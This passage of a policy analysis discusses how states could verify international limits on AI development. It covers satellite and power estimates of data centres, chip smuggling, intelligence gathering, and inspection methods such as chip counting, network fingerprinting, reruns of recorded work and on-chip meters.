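Chips are harder to place in the theory. Vaynman and Volpe leave microprocessors out of their dataset because they are components, not weapons, and say that most of the excluded technologies would be hard to distinguish and highly integrated. That fairly describes chips if a treaty bans only their military use, since a hospital and an army can use the same chip. But if a treaty limits the total number of advanced AI chips, monitors do not need to know what each one is for. The ban on all motor vehicles would have worked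 the same way.

| What an agreement would limit | Likely place in the theory | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI systems | Dead zone | Vaynman and Volpe's own placement |
| Particular trained models or algorithms | Dead zone | Inferred from their reasoning about code |
| Military use of advanced chips | Dead zone | Inferred from their remark about excluded technologies |
| Total number of advanced AI chips | Same box as warships | Inferred; chips are a recognisable product but have many uses |
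| Number or size of large AI data centres | Same box as warships | Inferred; the sites are large but serve many customers |
| What a data centre computes | Dead zone | Inferred; the same machines can do permitted or banned work |

How hard a data centre is to monitor therefore depends on the rule. Large data centres, like battleships, are easy to count. It is harder to find out whether one is training a banned model, just as it is hard to find out why a laboratory is growing a microbe, because the building looks the same either way. Chips are much easier to hide than battleships, so a limit on their number would probably need sales records or some restricted inspections.

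Limits that ignore purpose also restrict civilian work. Limits set high enough to affect only the largest training projects would restrict less of it, but they would weaken over time. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a given level of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a developer could get the same result with one-sixteenth of the compute after three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to maintain its effect, and then look for smaller and less conspicuous data centres.

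## Monitoring AI development from outside

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it needs land, electricity and a lot of cooling, but outsiders cannot tell from the building what its chips are doing. A state can monitor a rival's AI development without its consent by photographing the buildings, estimating their power use, tracing chips and spending, intercepting messages and recruiting insiders. Intelligence agencies do not publish how well they do this, so the best public evidence comes from researchers who use commercial satellite images and public records, especially those at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute.

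### Buildings, cooling and heat

Epoch AI's analysts usually learn of a data centre from the news, a company announcement or social media, and then look for it in satellite images. For example, after a newspaper reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, analysts searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

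Finding a site without such a clue is harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that even very large data centres may look too generic to identify from scratch. A building with cooling equipment and generators may be an ordinary data centre that stores files and runs websites. Some Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. An intelligence agency has more images than Epoch and can search more widely, but it still has to tell AI data centres apart from buildings that look like them.

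Satellite images are most useful during construction. In April 2025 Khazna, a company building a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not look nearly complete until August.

A finished site changes less on the outside, but images can still show whether it is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia building by building. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. In images from June 2025, coloured smears appeared over some of the fans, which happens when something moves while a satellite photographs it. Later images showed cars parked outside and water vapour above the cooling towers. By August 2026 Epoch judged that three buildings were operating.

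Thermal images could provide similar evidence, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Wasil, Reed and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed sites (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). In March 2026, SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of 3.5 metres, which the Federation of American Scientists expects to be sharp enough to show useful detail on buildings. But factories and ordinary data centres also give off heat, so a warm roof shows only that some kind of equipment is running.

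### From fans to megawatts

To estimate a site's computing capacity, Epoch first estimates its IT power, which is the electricity its computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. One method starts from the cooling equipment:

IT power = (capacity of each cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Analysts estimate each cooling unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit implied about 212 megawatts.

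If analysts know how many chips a site has, they can use a more reliable formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates the power needed by the computing equipment at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis. In a filing for investors, SpaceX described groups of chips with about 210, 220 and more than 400 megawatts of server power, or about 830 in total. *Colossus 2* multiplies this total by 1.14 to allow for other computing equipment, which gives 946 megawatts. Estimates based on the visible cooling equipment and the gas turbines were about 850 and 900 megawatts, respectively.

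The cooling estimate was therefore only about 10% below the figure in the filing. That is impressive, but the analysts already had the filing when they compared the two, and a secretive government would not publish one.

Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 946 megawatts, that is a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 megawatts, though the agreement between methods suggests a smaller error at Colossus 2. Analysts can make larger errors when they misidentify equipment. They once mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

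The estimates also go out of date quickly. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, second to an Amazon site in Indiana at 1,037. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which makes it the largest known site.

Converting power into computing capacity adds more uncertainty, because Epoch AI often has to infer which chips a site contains from what its owner was buying a few months earlier. Horinger's estimated 170 megawatts is 18% of the 946 megawatts at Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at only 7% of Colossus 2's, mainly because its Huawei chips do less work per watt. An analyst who assumed Horinger used the same chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate its capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

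In December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had covered only 10–20%. Some of the remaining capacity is missing because Epoch deliberately concentrates on large, recent sites, not because it is hidden. But a government that wanted to know a rival's total capacity would have to find the smaller and older sites too.

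### Electricity

Wasil and colleagues suggest measuring the energy that reaches a data centre and using it to estimate how much computing is done there. They expect that, without more precise methods, this would reveal only large violations.

In the United States, some of the data are public. The utility in Memphis marked two substations near the first Colossus site on a satellite image and gave their capacities as 8 and 150 megawatts. A later image showed a third substation about as large as the second, which suggested another 150 megawatts, and the utility's announcement gave the same figure. In a country that keeps such data secret, a foreign government might have to steal them.

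Grid data also miss electricity that a site generates itself. Much of the power for Colossus 2 comes from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Analysts can count turbines from above, and aerial photographs of the first Colossus site showed 35 when the company had permission for only 15. But turbines and substations indicate only how much power a site could use, and actual consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch. High consumption also doesn't prove that a site is used for AI, because metal smelters and cryptocurrency mines can use a great deal of electricity too.

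### Chips and customs records

A government can estimate how many AI chips a country could have, without visiting a factory, by studying the companies that make them. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output partly from its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and which therefore sets a rough ceiling on production. For 2026, it estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing capacity from each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce only about 0.5% as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

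Chips are harder to follow after they are sold. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have evaded the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up the cases in indictments and news reports and found that they involved chips with the computing capacity of nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100s. Some of the allegations may be wrong, but many other shipments probably escaped notice.

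Epoch therefore modelled smuggling in two ways. One method started from the known cases and assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the total. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China by how many chips each might sell. The combined estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, which is more than the 1.1 million that Epoch attributed to Colossus 2 when it put the site at 946 megawatts.

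Discrepancies between two countries' trade records can be a sign of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how the countries classify goods or record where a shipment came from. Sudden growth in trade is even less conclusive. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose 366% in the year to March 2025, which could reflect smuggling or new Malaysian data centres. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, warns that its count of diverted chips almost certainly understates the total, because it includes only chips named in the available records.

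Even a perfect count of the chips in China would miss those that Chinese companies use abroad. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Customs checks for chips would not have detected this, because the engineers were carrying data.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, has estimated China's total AI computing power from both supply and demand. Its *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that the two estimates converged on about 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is encouraging, but the demand estimate depends on some rough guesses. For example, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that Chinese businesses use AI models through developers' interfaces about 40% as much as American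 businesses do.

### Money, messages and insiders

Large AI projects are expensive enough to leave financial traces. Epoch estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, two-thirds of it for servers and networks. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, much as they already report suspected money laundering. But buyers can hide behind shell companies, and a government can pay from a secret budget. The purchases would also look the same whether a project was permitted or banned.

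Intercepted messages, stolen documents and human sources are more likely than satellite images to reveal what a project is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes national intelligence among six main ways to verify rules on large-scale AI, but treats satellite images as a less robust supplement. This ranking makes sense for rules about models, data and code, which the paper aims to check. Satellites would matter much more for a rule about the size of buildings. The paper also says that the effectiveness of intelligence work is unclear and that third parties would find it hard to verify.

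A government may be unable to publish its best evidence without exposing the source, as the United States found with encrypted Soviet missile data. Insiders can lie, and even a truthful account may not settle the matter, as happened when Hussein Kamel described Iraq's weapons.

Wasil and colleagues propose rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers. They point to the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Such a scheme would work best in a country whose government supported it, because a foreign government could pay informants but could not stop their own government from arresting them.

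Hacking into a data centre's computers might reveal more than any photograph, but the victim could not easily tell whether the intruder meant to observe, steal the model or sabotage it. Such spying could therefore cause a crisis even if its only purpose was to check compliance with an agreement.

### The footprint of a training run

A monitor can estimate how much equipment a training run needs. Suppose that a run takes 10^26 operations and lasts 100 days, on chips that can do 10^15 operations a second but average 40% of that speed:

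- Each chip does 0.4 × 10^15 operations a second.
- There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so each chip does about 3.46 × 10^21 operations in total.
- Dividing 10^26 by that number gives about 29,000 chips.
- At 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of the server, they draw about 40 megawatts.

These figures are close to those of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. Epoch's data for the newer GB200 chips at Colossus 2 imply about 5 × 10^15 operations a second and 2.2 kilowatts per chip. Part of the gain comes from less precise 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes most leading developers now use for training.

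Training runs have grown as well. Epoch AI lists the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It estimates that the largest runs grow about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run a year later would take about 2.5 × 10^27 operations.

| Operations in the run | Speed of each chip, in operations per second | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
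| 10^26 | 10^15 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 5 × 10^15 | 5,800 | 13 megawatts |
| 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^15 | 29,000 | 63 megawatts |
| 2.5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^15 | 145,000 | 315 megawatts |

Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* provides a rough check. It uses Epoch's database and puts the highest power draw of any training run so far at over 100 megawatts, between the last two rows of the table.

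The largest runs need a site that a satellite can easily photograph, or several smaller sites working together. But a run of 10^26 operations once needed 40 megawatts and now needs about 13, and much smaller sites are harder to find. A developer that can wait longer for the run to finish needs even fewer chips. A limit set at a fixed number of operations would therefore become harder to monitor from outside each time chips improved.

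The calculation also works in reverse, from a site's chips to the training it could do, but it gives only a maximum. With 1.1 million H100-equivalents running at 40% of full speed, Colossus 2 could do about 7.6 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, enough for three training runs of the largest size in the table or 76 of the smallest. If the whole site were answering users' questions, there would be no training runs. Counting launchers under SALT II likewise gave only a maximum number of warheads.

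### What outsiders can and cannot count

| What a government wants to know | How well it can tell from outside |
|---|---|
| Where the very large sites are | Well, especially during construction |
| How much power a known site can use | Roughly, often within a factor of 1.4 |
| Whether the site is running | Fairly well, from fans, vapour and perhaps heat |
| How many AI chips a country has | Poorly, especially if smuggling is common |
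| Whether a site is training models or serving users | Not from images, but possibly from insiders or intercepted messages |
| What algorithms a developer has discovered | Only from insiders, intercepted messages or publications |
| Who has a copy of a model's weights | Very poorly |

Training and serving use many of the same chips, and one site may do both for several companies. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of Colossus 2, based on public reports rather than the images. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how five leading developers divide their computing among research, training and serving, but these company-wide estimates do not show what a particular building is used for.

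Better algorithms let a developer get the same result with fewer chips, and the building does not have to change. Copying a model is even harder to detect. A model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, can fit on ordinary storage drives. A state that steals them gets the result of a huge training run without building anything a satellite could photograph, though it still needs chips to run the model on a large scale.

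### Which limits could rest on closed monitoring

The most suitable limit would be a cap on the size of individual data centres, set high enough that only very large sites could break it. Like the limit on missile silos, it would apply to something that satellites can find and count. If the cap were 1,000 megawatts and errors were equally likely in either direction, an analyst with Epoch's accuracy could be about 90% sure of a violation once the estimate reached 1,400 megawatts. The parties would have to tolerate uncertainty about sites just above the cap or agree to share data about sites close to it.

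A freeze on building new large sites would be easier to check, because analysts would only have to notice cleared land, a large new hall and cooling equipment, not estimate power precisely. The amount of warning depends on the site. Horinger's first building began operating about 20 months after land clearing started. At Colossus 2, which used an existing building, the first group of chips was running in less than eight months.

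A cap on each site would not limit a country's total capacity, and a developer could get around it by linking several smaller sites. A treaty could count neighbouring buildings as one site, as Epoch generally does if they are less than 10 kilometres apart, but that would not cover more distant sites with fast connections. A cap on total capacity would cover them, but it would require a much better count of small sites and chips than closed monitoring now provides.

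An agreement could also make closed monitoring easier. Wasil and colleagues suggest promises not to interfere with remote sensing, like those in START. The parties could also agree not to cover cooling equipment, much as SALT II banned silo shelters that impeded monitoring.

Monitoring from outside would be poorly suited to enforcing limits on what a data centre does, because the owner could start a banned training run without changing anything visible. A 100-day run might be over before an insider reported it. Checking compliance would require access to the site or its chips.

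### Why the United States is easier to watch

Chinese analysts can learn a great deal about American data centres from public sources. Building and air-quality permits for these sites often list generators and include blueprints. Utilities announce large new connections, listed companies disclose their spending, and local opponents photograph sites from the air.

Far less is public about China. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in Epoch's database were Chinese when it used the data, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute that counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024. Many of the 250 may be small or unfinished, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but they suggest that Epoch's coverage of China is thin. Chinese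 substations are also often indoors, which hides one of the features analysts look for. ChinaTalk has argued that the US government needs more information about who uses American chips to know how much computing power China has.

China does release some information. In September 2026, a local government announced that another building at Horinger had passed its completion checks, and Epoch used the notice to estimate when the building would start running. But American companies keep algorithms and many computing contracts secret. The difference in openness between the two countries is greatest for buildings and power supplies, and smaller for research.

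American intelligence agencies can partly make up for this with satellites and spies, as they did during the Cold War. But if an agreement relied only on closed monitoring, Washington would still worry more about undiscovered Chinese sites, while Beijing could find most large American sites but would not know what the leading companies were doing inside them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think good intelligence could restrain AI development even without an agreement. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise it in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* as a situation in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither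 superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

Fujimoto and Benz call this an example of arms control, but it does not require anyone to agree to a limit. It resembles the case in Coe and Vaynman's model where no deal is possible and the monitor turns to limited strikes. The threat can deter only if rivals can detect a dangerous project before it succeeds, distinguish it from ordinary AI development, and find equipment whose loss would stop it.

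Critics doubt that intelligence would be good enough to identify dangerous AI projects. Satellites can find a huge data centre, but they cannot show whether it is training a model meant to dominate rivals or one meant to write software. Suppose a country has 20 large sites, one of which hosts a dangerous project, and its rival's intelligence has a 90% chance of flagging that site and a 10% chance of flagging each harmless one. On average, it will flag 0.9 dangerous sites and 1.9 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged sites will be harmless. It will also miss the dangerous project one time in ten.

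A supporter could reply that even a moderate risk of sabotage might deter a decisive project. If the project required hundreds of megawatts and thousands of staff, its leaders would have to expect satellites to photograph it and spies to get in. This argument is reasonable if progress continues to depend on enormous sites, but weaker if a better algorithm or stolen weights could provide the same advantage. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Kissinger and Allison, stress that AI is digital and that advances can occur in small laboratories and computing clusters, whereas nuclear weapons need extensive physical infrastructure.

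Sabotage might also achieve less than planned. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, inspectors lost track of uranium they had previously measured, and a trained model is far easier to copy and move than uranium. The threat of attack would also give governments a reason to disguise data centres or spread them out, whereas under an agreement they might leave the sites visible to reassure each other.

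## Inspecting AI data centres

Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but only the watched state can give the access needed to check what its chips are computing. Daley gives an example of an agreement that would need such access. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and carry it out only under monitoring. Each government would then want to know:

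- whether the declared chips are really at the declared sites
- whether those chips did only the declared work
- whether that work kept to the rules
- whether the other side has hidden large numbers of chips elsewhere

Inspections of declared sites can help with everything except hidden chips. A government would have to find those with satellites, sales records and informants before it could send anyone to look. The main methods, roughly from least to most intrusive, are:

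| Method | Claim it tests | What it could expose | Ready in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and sealing chips | The declared chips are at the site | The site's size, layout and equipment | Yes |
| Cameras | Nobody has moved or rewired the chips | Staff, repairs and working routines | Yes |
| Network and power monitoring | The chips did only the work on record | When and how hard the chips work | Designs and laboratory tests |
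| Rerunning recorded work | The records are true | Models, data and code, if the facility leaks | No, because it needs a facility that both sides trust |
| Chips that report their own use | The chips stayed within agreed limits | Little by design, but a hidden flaw could expose a lot | No |
| Staff interviews | Any of the above, and whether a secret project exists | Anything the employee knows | Yes, but nobody knows how well they would work |

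### Counting chips and watching them

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visits in which inspectors count a data centre's chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could check a random sample of serial numbers rather than every one. If 1% of the chips at a site were missing or fake, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

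But a serial number may be only a label, which can be copied. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe an American indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly put copied labels on non-working replica servers to stand in for servers already shipped. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone who shows them round, make sure that the equipment runs, and look for signs of tampering on the labels. Inspectors also need a reliable record of which chips should be there, or they can count only what the host shows them.

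Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but the host could stage the scene or fake the pictures with AI. Avellar and Grunewald rate video inspections as moderately effective and visits as highly effective.

A chip could also help to prove its own location. Servers in known places would send it a message and time its signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip is in roughly the right region, but not in the right building. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could extract the secret key a chip uses to sign its replies and have another device answer in the chip's place.

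Even a simple count of chips reveals something of military value. Daley points out that the count could help a rival judge how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, and that the same chips may serve businesses and intelligence agencies. The University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors have less to see.

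### Monitoring cables and power

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre without showing it to the inspectors. It would sit on every cable to the outside world and work like this:

1. The device cleans each packet of data. It replaces fields in which the owner could hide a message with random numbers that both sides helped to generate, and it evens out the timing.
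2. It computes a hash of the contents, the same kind of fingerprint that Patton and Podvig suggest for lists of missile silos.
3. It sends only the hashes to the inspecting side. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of this signal, so the owner can check that nothing else is leaving.
4. The owner stores the full data. The inspecting side later picks some hashes at random, and the owner must produce matching data inside a secure facility.

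If the owner had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other controlled, which is a major advantage because a skilled adversary can hide flaws in a chip during design or manufacture, and no single test reliably finds them.

The device would not stop an undeclared training run inside the building, but it would make the resulting model hard to send out over the network. Guards or cameras would still be needed to prevent anyone from carrying the model out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. A system for a site with 100,000 chips would be a much larger job.

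A cruder method is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per correction, one full exchange is two terabytes. That would take about four and a half hours over a link of one gigabit per second. The same link could carry about 600,000 word fragments of chatbot replies every second, at 200 bytes each. The limit would therefore block ordinary large-scale training but still let the chips serve users. Inspectors would learn almost nothing from it, and it needs only small changes to existing equipment. However, developers are learning to train models with less communication, which would make the limit less effective.

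Power sensors might show what kind of work the chips are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. But the owners in those tests cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the method against owners who disguise their work. Even without disguise, software that wrongly flagged 5% of the groups of chips doing permitted work would raise 50 false alarms at a site with 1,000 such groups.

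*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies disguised workloads using recordings of the current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws. In some of the recordings, training is hidden among declared work for users. This is a useful start, but it is still laboratory work on one type of chip.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

The most direct way to test a record of computing is to repeat part of it. The data centre would regularly save the state of a training run, along with the code and data that produced the next state. Inspectors would pick a few of the steps between saved states, and a separate facility would rerun them. If the results matched the saved states, the record of those steps would probably be accurate.

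The results need not match exactly, because chips round numbers and small differences build up. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a commercial version, in which customers check a company's work by rerunning blocks of it inside a protected part of a processor. The system uses hashes to confirm that nobody has changed the data, and accepts numerical results that agree within a small tolerance.

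Rival states would find it hard to set up a facility that both trust. The owner would have to bring in model weights, code and training data, which are among its most valuable secrets. The inspecting side would have to be sure that the machines there were not rigged to show a match. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The INF Treaty's CargoScan posed a similar problem on a much smaller scale, and the two sides took about two years to get it working.

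Rerunning can test only recorded work. To look for unrecorded work, inspectors would add up the hours each chip was available and subtract the hours accounted for in the records. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100 chips, and its records account for 95% of their time over 100 days. The remaining 12 million chip-hours would be enough for about 1.7 × 10^25 operations at 40% of full speed. The owner could have hidden 17 runs of 10^24 operations in that gap, but not one of 10^26. An agreement with a lower limit would therefore need more complete records.

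### Chips that report their own use

A chip could count its own operations and report the total, or stop when it reached an agreed limit. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to withstand a government trying to falsify their readings.

Ansari describes two more secure designs. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which uses up a permitted allowance as the chip works. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other puts a guard processor next to the chip in a tamper-proof case. According to an estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into wide enough use. If they started now, they would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful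 about one version of the guard processor, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips.

In principle, this method reveals the least, because the chip could report a single number. But Chinese officials would have to trust a meter inside an American-designed chip, or American officials would have to trust one inside a Chinese chip. If the meter can also stop the chip, an enemy might use it to do so. Baker and colleagues suggest that stopping a chip should require approval from several parties. Ansari argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can tell afterwards that someone has tampered with it. The IAEA takes the same approach with its seals.

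### Interviewing staff

Interviews need no new technology and can uncover things that leave no trace on a chip, such as the discovery of a better algorithm. They are also the hardest method to limit to what the treaty covers. An engineer who explains why a training run was legal may also reveal how the model works, and the inspector cannot forget it. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple and well precedented, but say their effectiveness depends on how loyal accomplices are and how well they lie. They add that better lie detectors might help but would be easy to abuse.

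Article X of the draft treaty against superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It* would encourage informants by cancelling confidentiality agreements that prevented them from reporting violations, forbidding retaliation against their families, and obliging member states to offer them asylum. These protections would help employees who could leave the country, but would do less for an engineer whose government was running a secret project and controlled the border.

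### Four proposals and how much access they assume

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for monitoring AI agreements and finds that most use slight variants of the same tools. Four of the proposals are the Oxford report, Scher and Thiergart's survey, Baker and colleagues' six-layer scheme, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). All four include inspectors, cameras, monitoring devices on and off the chip, and interviews. They differ mainly in how much access they assume.

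| Proposal | Rules to check | Main way to check computing | Protection of secrets | What could work now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Several kinds, including rules on computing in data centres | Special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified | Strong enough for military and intelligence uses | Sharing chips or knowledge, but not rules on computing |
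| Scher and Thiergart | Where chips are, how large training runs are, and whether model tests are genuine | Partial reruns, slow links and guard processors | A jointly trusted facility, or less protection if inspectors get more access | Counting chips, and more if inspectors get enough access |
| Baker and colleagues | Rules on models, data and code in projects that use thousands of chips for months | Chip security features, network taps and power sensors | Confidential analysis, and no monitoring of smaller projects | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence |
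| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24 operations, and approval needed above 10^22 | Inspectors with continuing access to the chips | Limited; they accept a risk of leaks | The whole agreement, if governments wanted it |

The six layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme are the three kinds of device in the table plus whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get around the three device layers for now.

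Access can make up for some of this immature technology. If no tamper-proof meter exists, inspectors can stay at the site and watch the equipment. If software can't distinguish training from other work, the host can temporarily let inspectors read its code, which provides correctly labelled examples for the software to learn from. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if nothing else works, the operator can switch the chips off and inspectors can check that they stay off.

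Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, though five years of serious effort could change that. Scher and colleagues think their agreement, which includes such rules, would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. They appear to disagree because they make different assumptions about what inspectors may see. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work that inspectors must not see, while Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. The plan from Scher and colleagues suits governments that fear superintelligence more than they fear each other, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

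Their agreement would also ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to do 10^22 operations and about five years to do 10^24. One small unmonitored site is therefore not much of a threat, but 100 of them working together could reach 10^24 operations in 18 days if the links between them were fast enough not to slow them down. Such sites would also be far too small to find by satellite, a method Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliable only for sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of an agreement to fail as the limit falls.

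*Article X* proposes challenge inspections for suspected hidden sites. A majority of the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each one, and no country would face more than 20 a year. The host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and meanwhile officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving. That should stop the host from removing thousands of chips, but the host could still delete files, so an inspection would be better at proving that a secret data centre existed than at showing what it had been used for.

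### Who would inspect

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), also from the Uppsala research event, looks at who carried out inspections under past treaties. It covers 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time, and international organisations supplied the inspectors 4.9% of the time. In treaties with more members, international organisations supplied them 47.4% of the time. These organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

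One proposal is for a new organisation to monitor a treaty with many members. It would work with industry, as the body enforcing the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and run a permanent monitoring network like the one for the nuclear test ban. The network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked odd or a member asked.

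Unusual data could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no state had to accuse a powerful one, which governments are often reluctant to do. But false alarms would then lead to inspections too, and a state worried about spying would probably want some way to object.

In the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 22 states promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means. This is a precedent for protecting such means in a treaty with many members, although Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that would be novel, because all ten non-interference clauses in their data come from two-party treaties.

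An AI inspectorate would need people who understand the newest systems, and companies could easily hire them away. Inspectors at the existing organisations earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The agreement in Daley's example has only two parties, and states in two-party agreements have nearly always inspected each other, so the historical pattern does not clearly favour an international body. A joint American–Chinese team would be simpler to set up than an international body, but each side's inspectors would work for the government the other side feared most.

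### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that fear of spying and demands for proof could feed each other:

1. A state fears that inspectors will learn its secrets, so it restricts the data it gives them.
2. With less data, the other side is less sure that the state is complying.
3. Politicians and officials who distrust the agreement use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. A higher standard requires more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

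AI speeds up the extraction of secrets from inspection data, because software that finds violations can also find secrets. For example, it might infer from a series of simple compliance reports how often a laboratory runs large experiments. The inspected state must also worry that better software could extract more from the same records years later.

In the earlier numerical example of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis could prevent a deal. A deal was possible when openness moved 3 units of conflict value to the monitor for each unit of detection, but not when it moved more than about 5.6. If new software doubled what inspectors learned about compliance and quadrupled what they learned about everything else, the rate would rise from 3 to 6, and the deal would no longer be possible.

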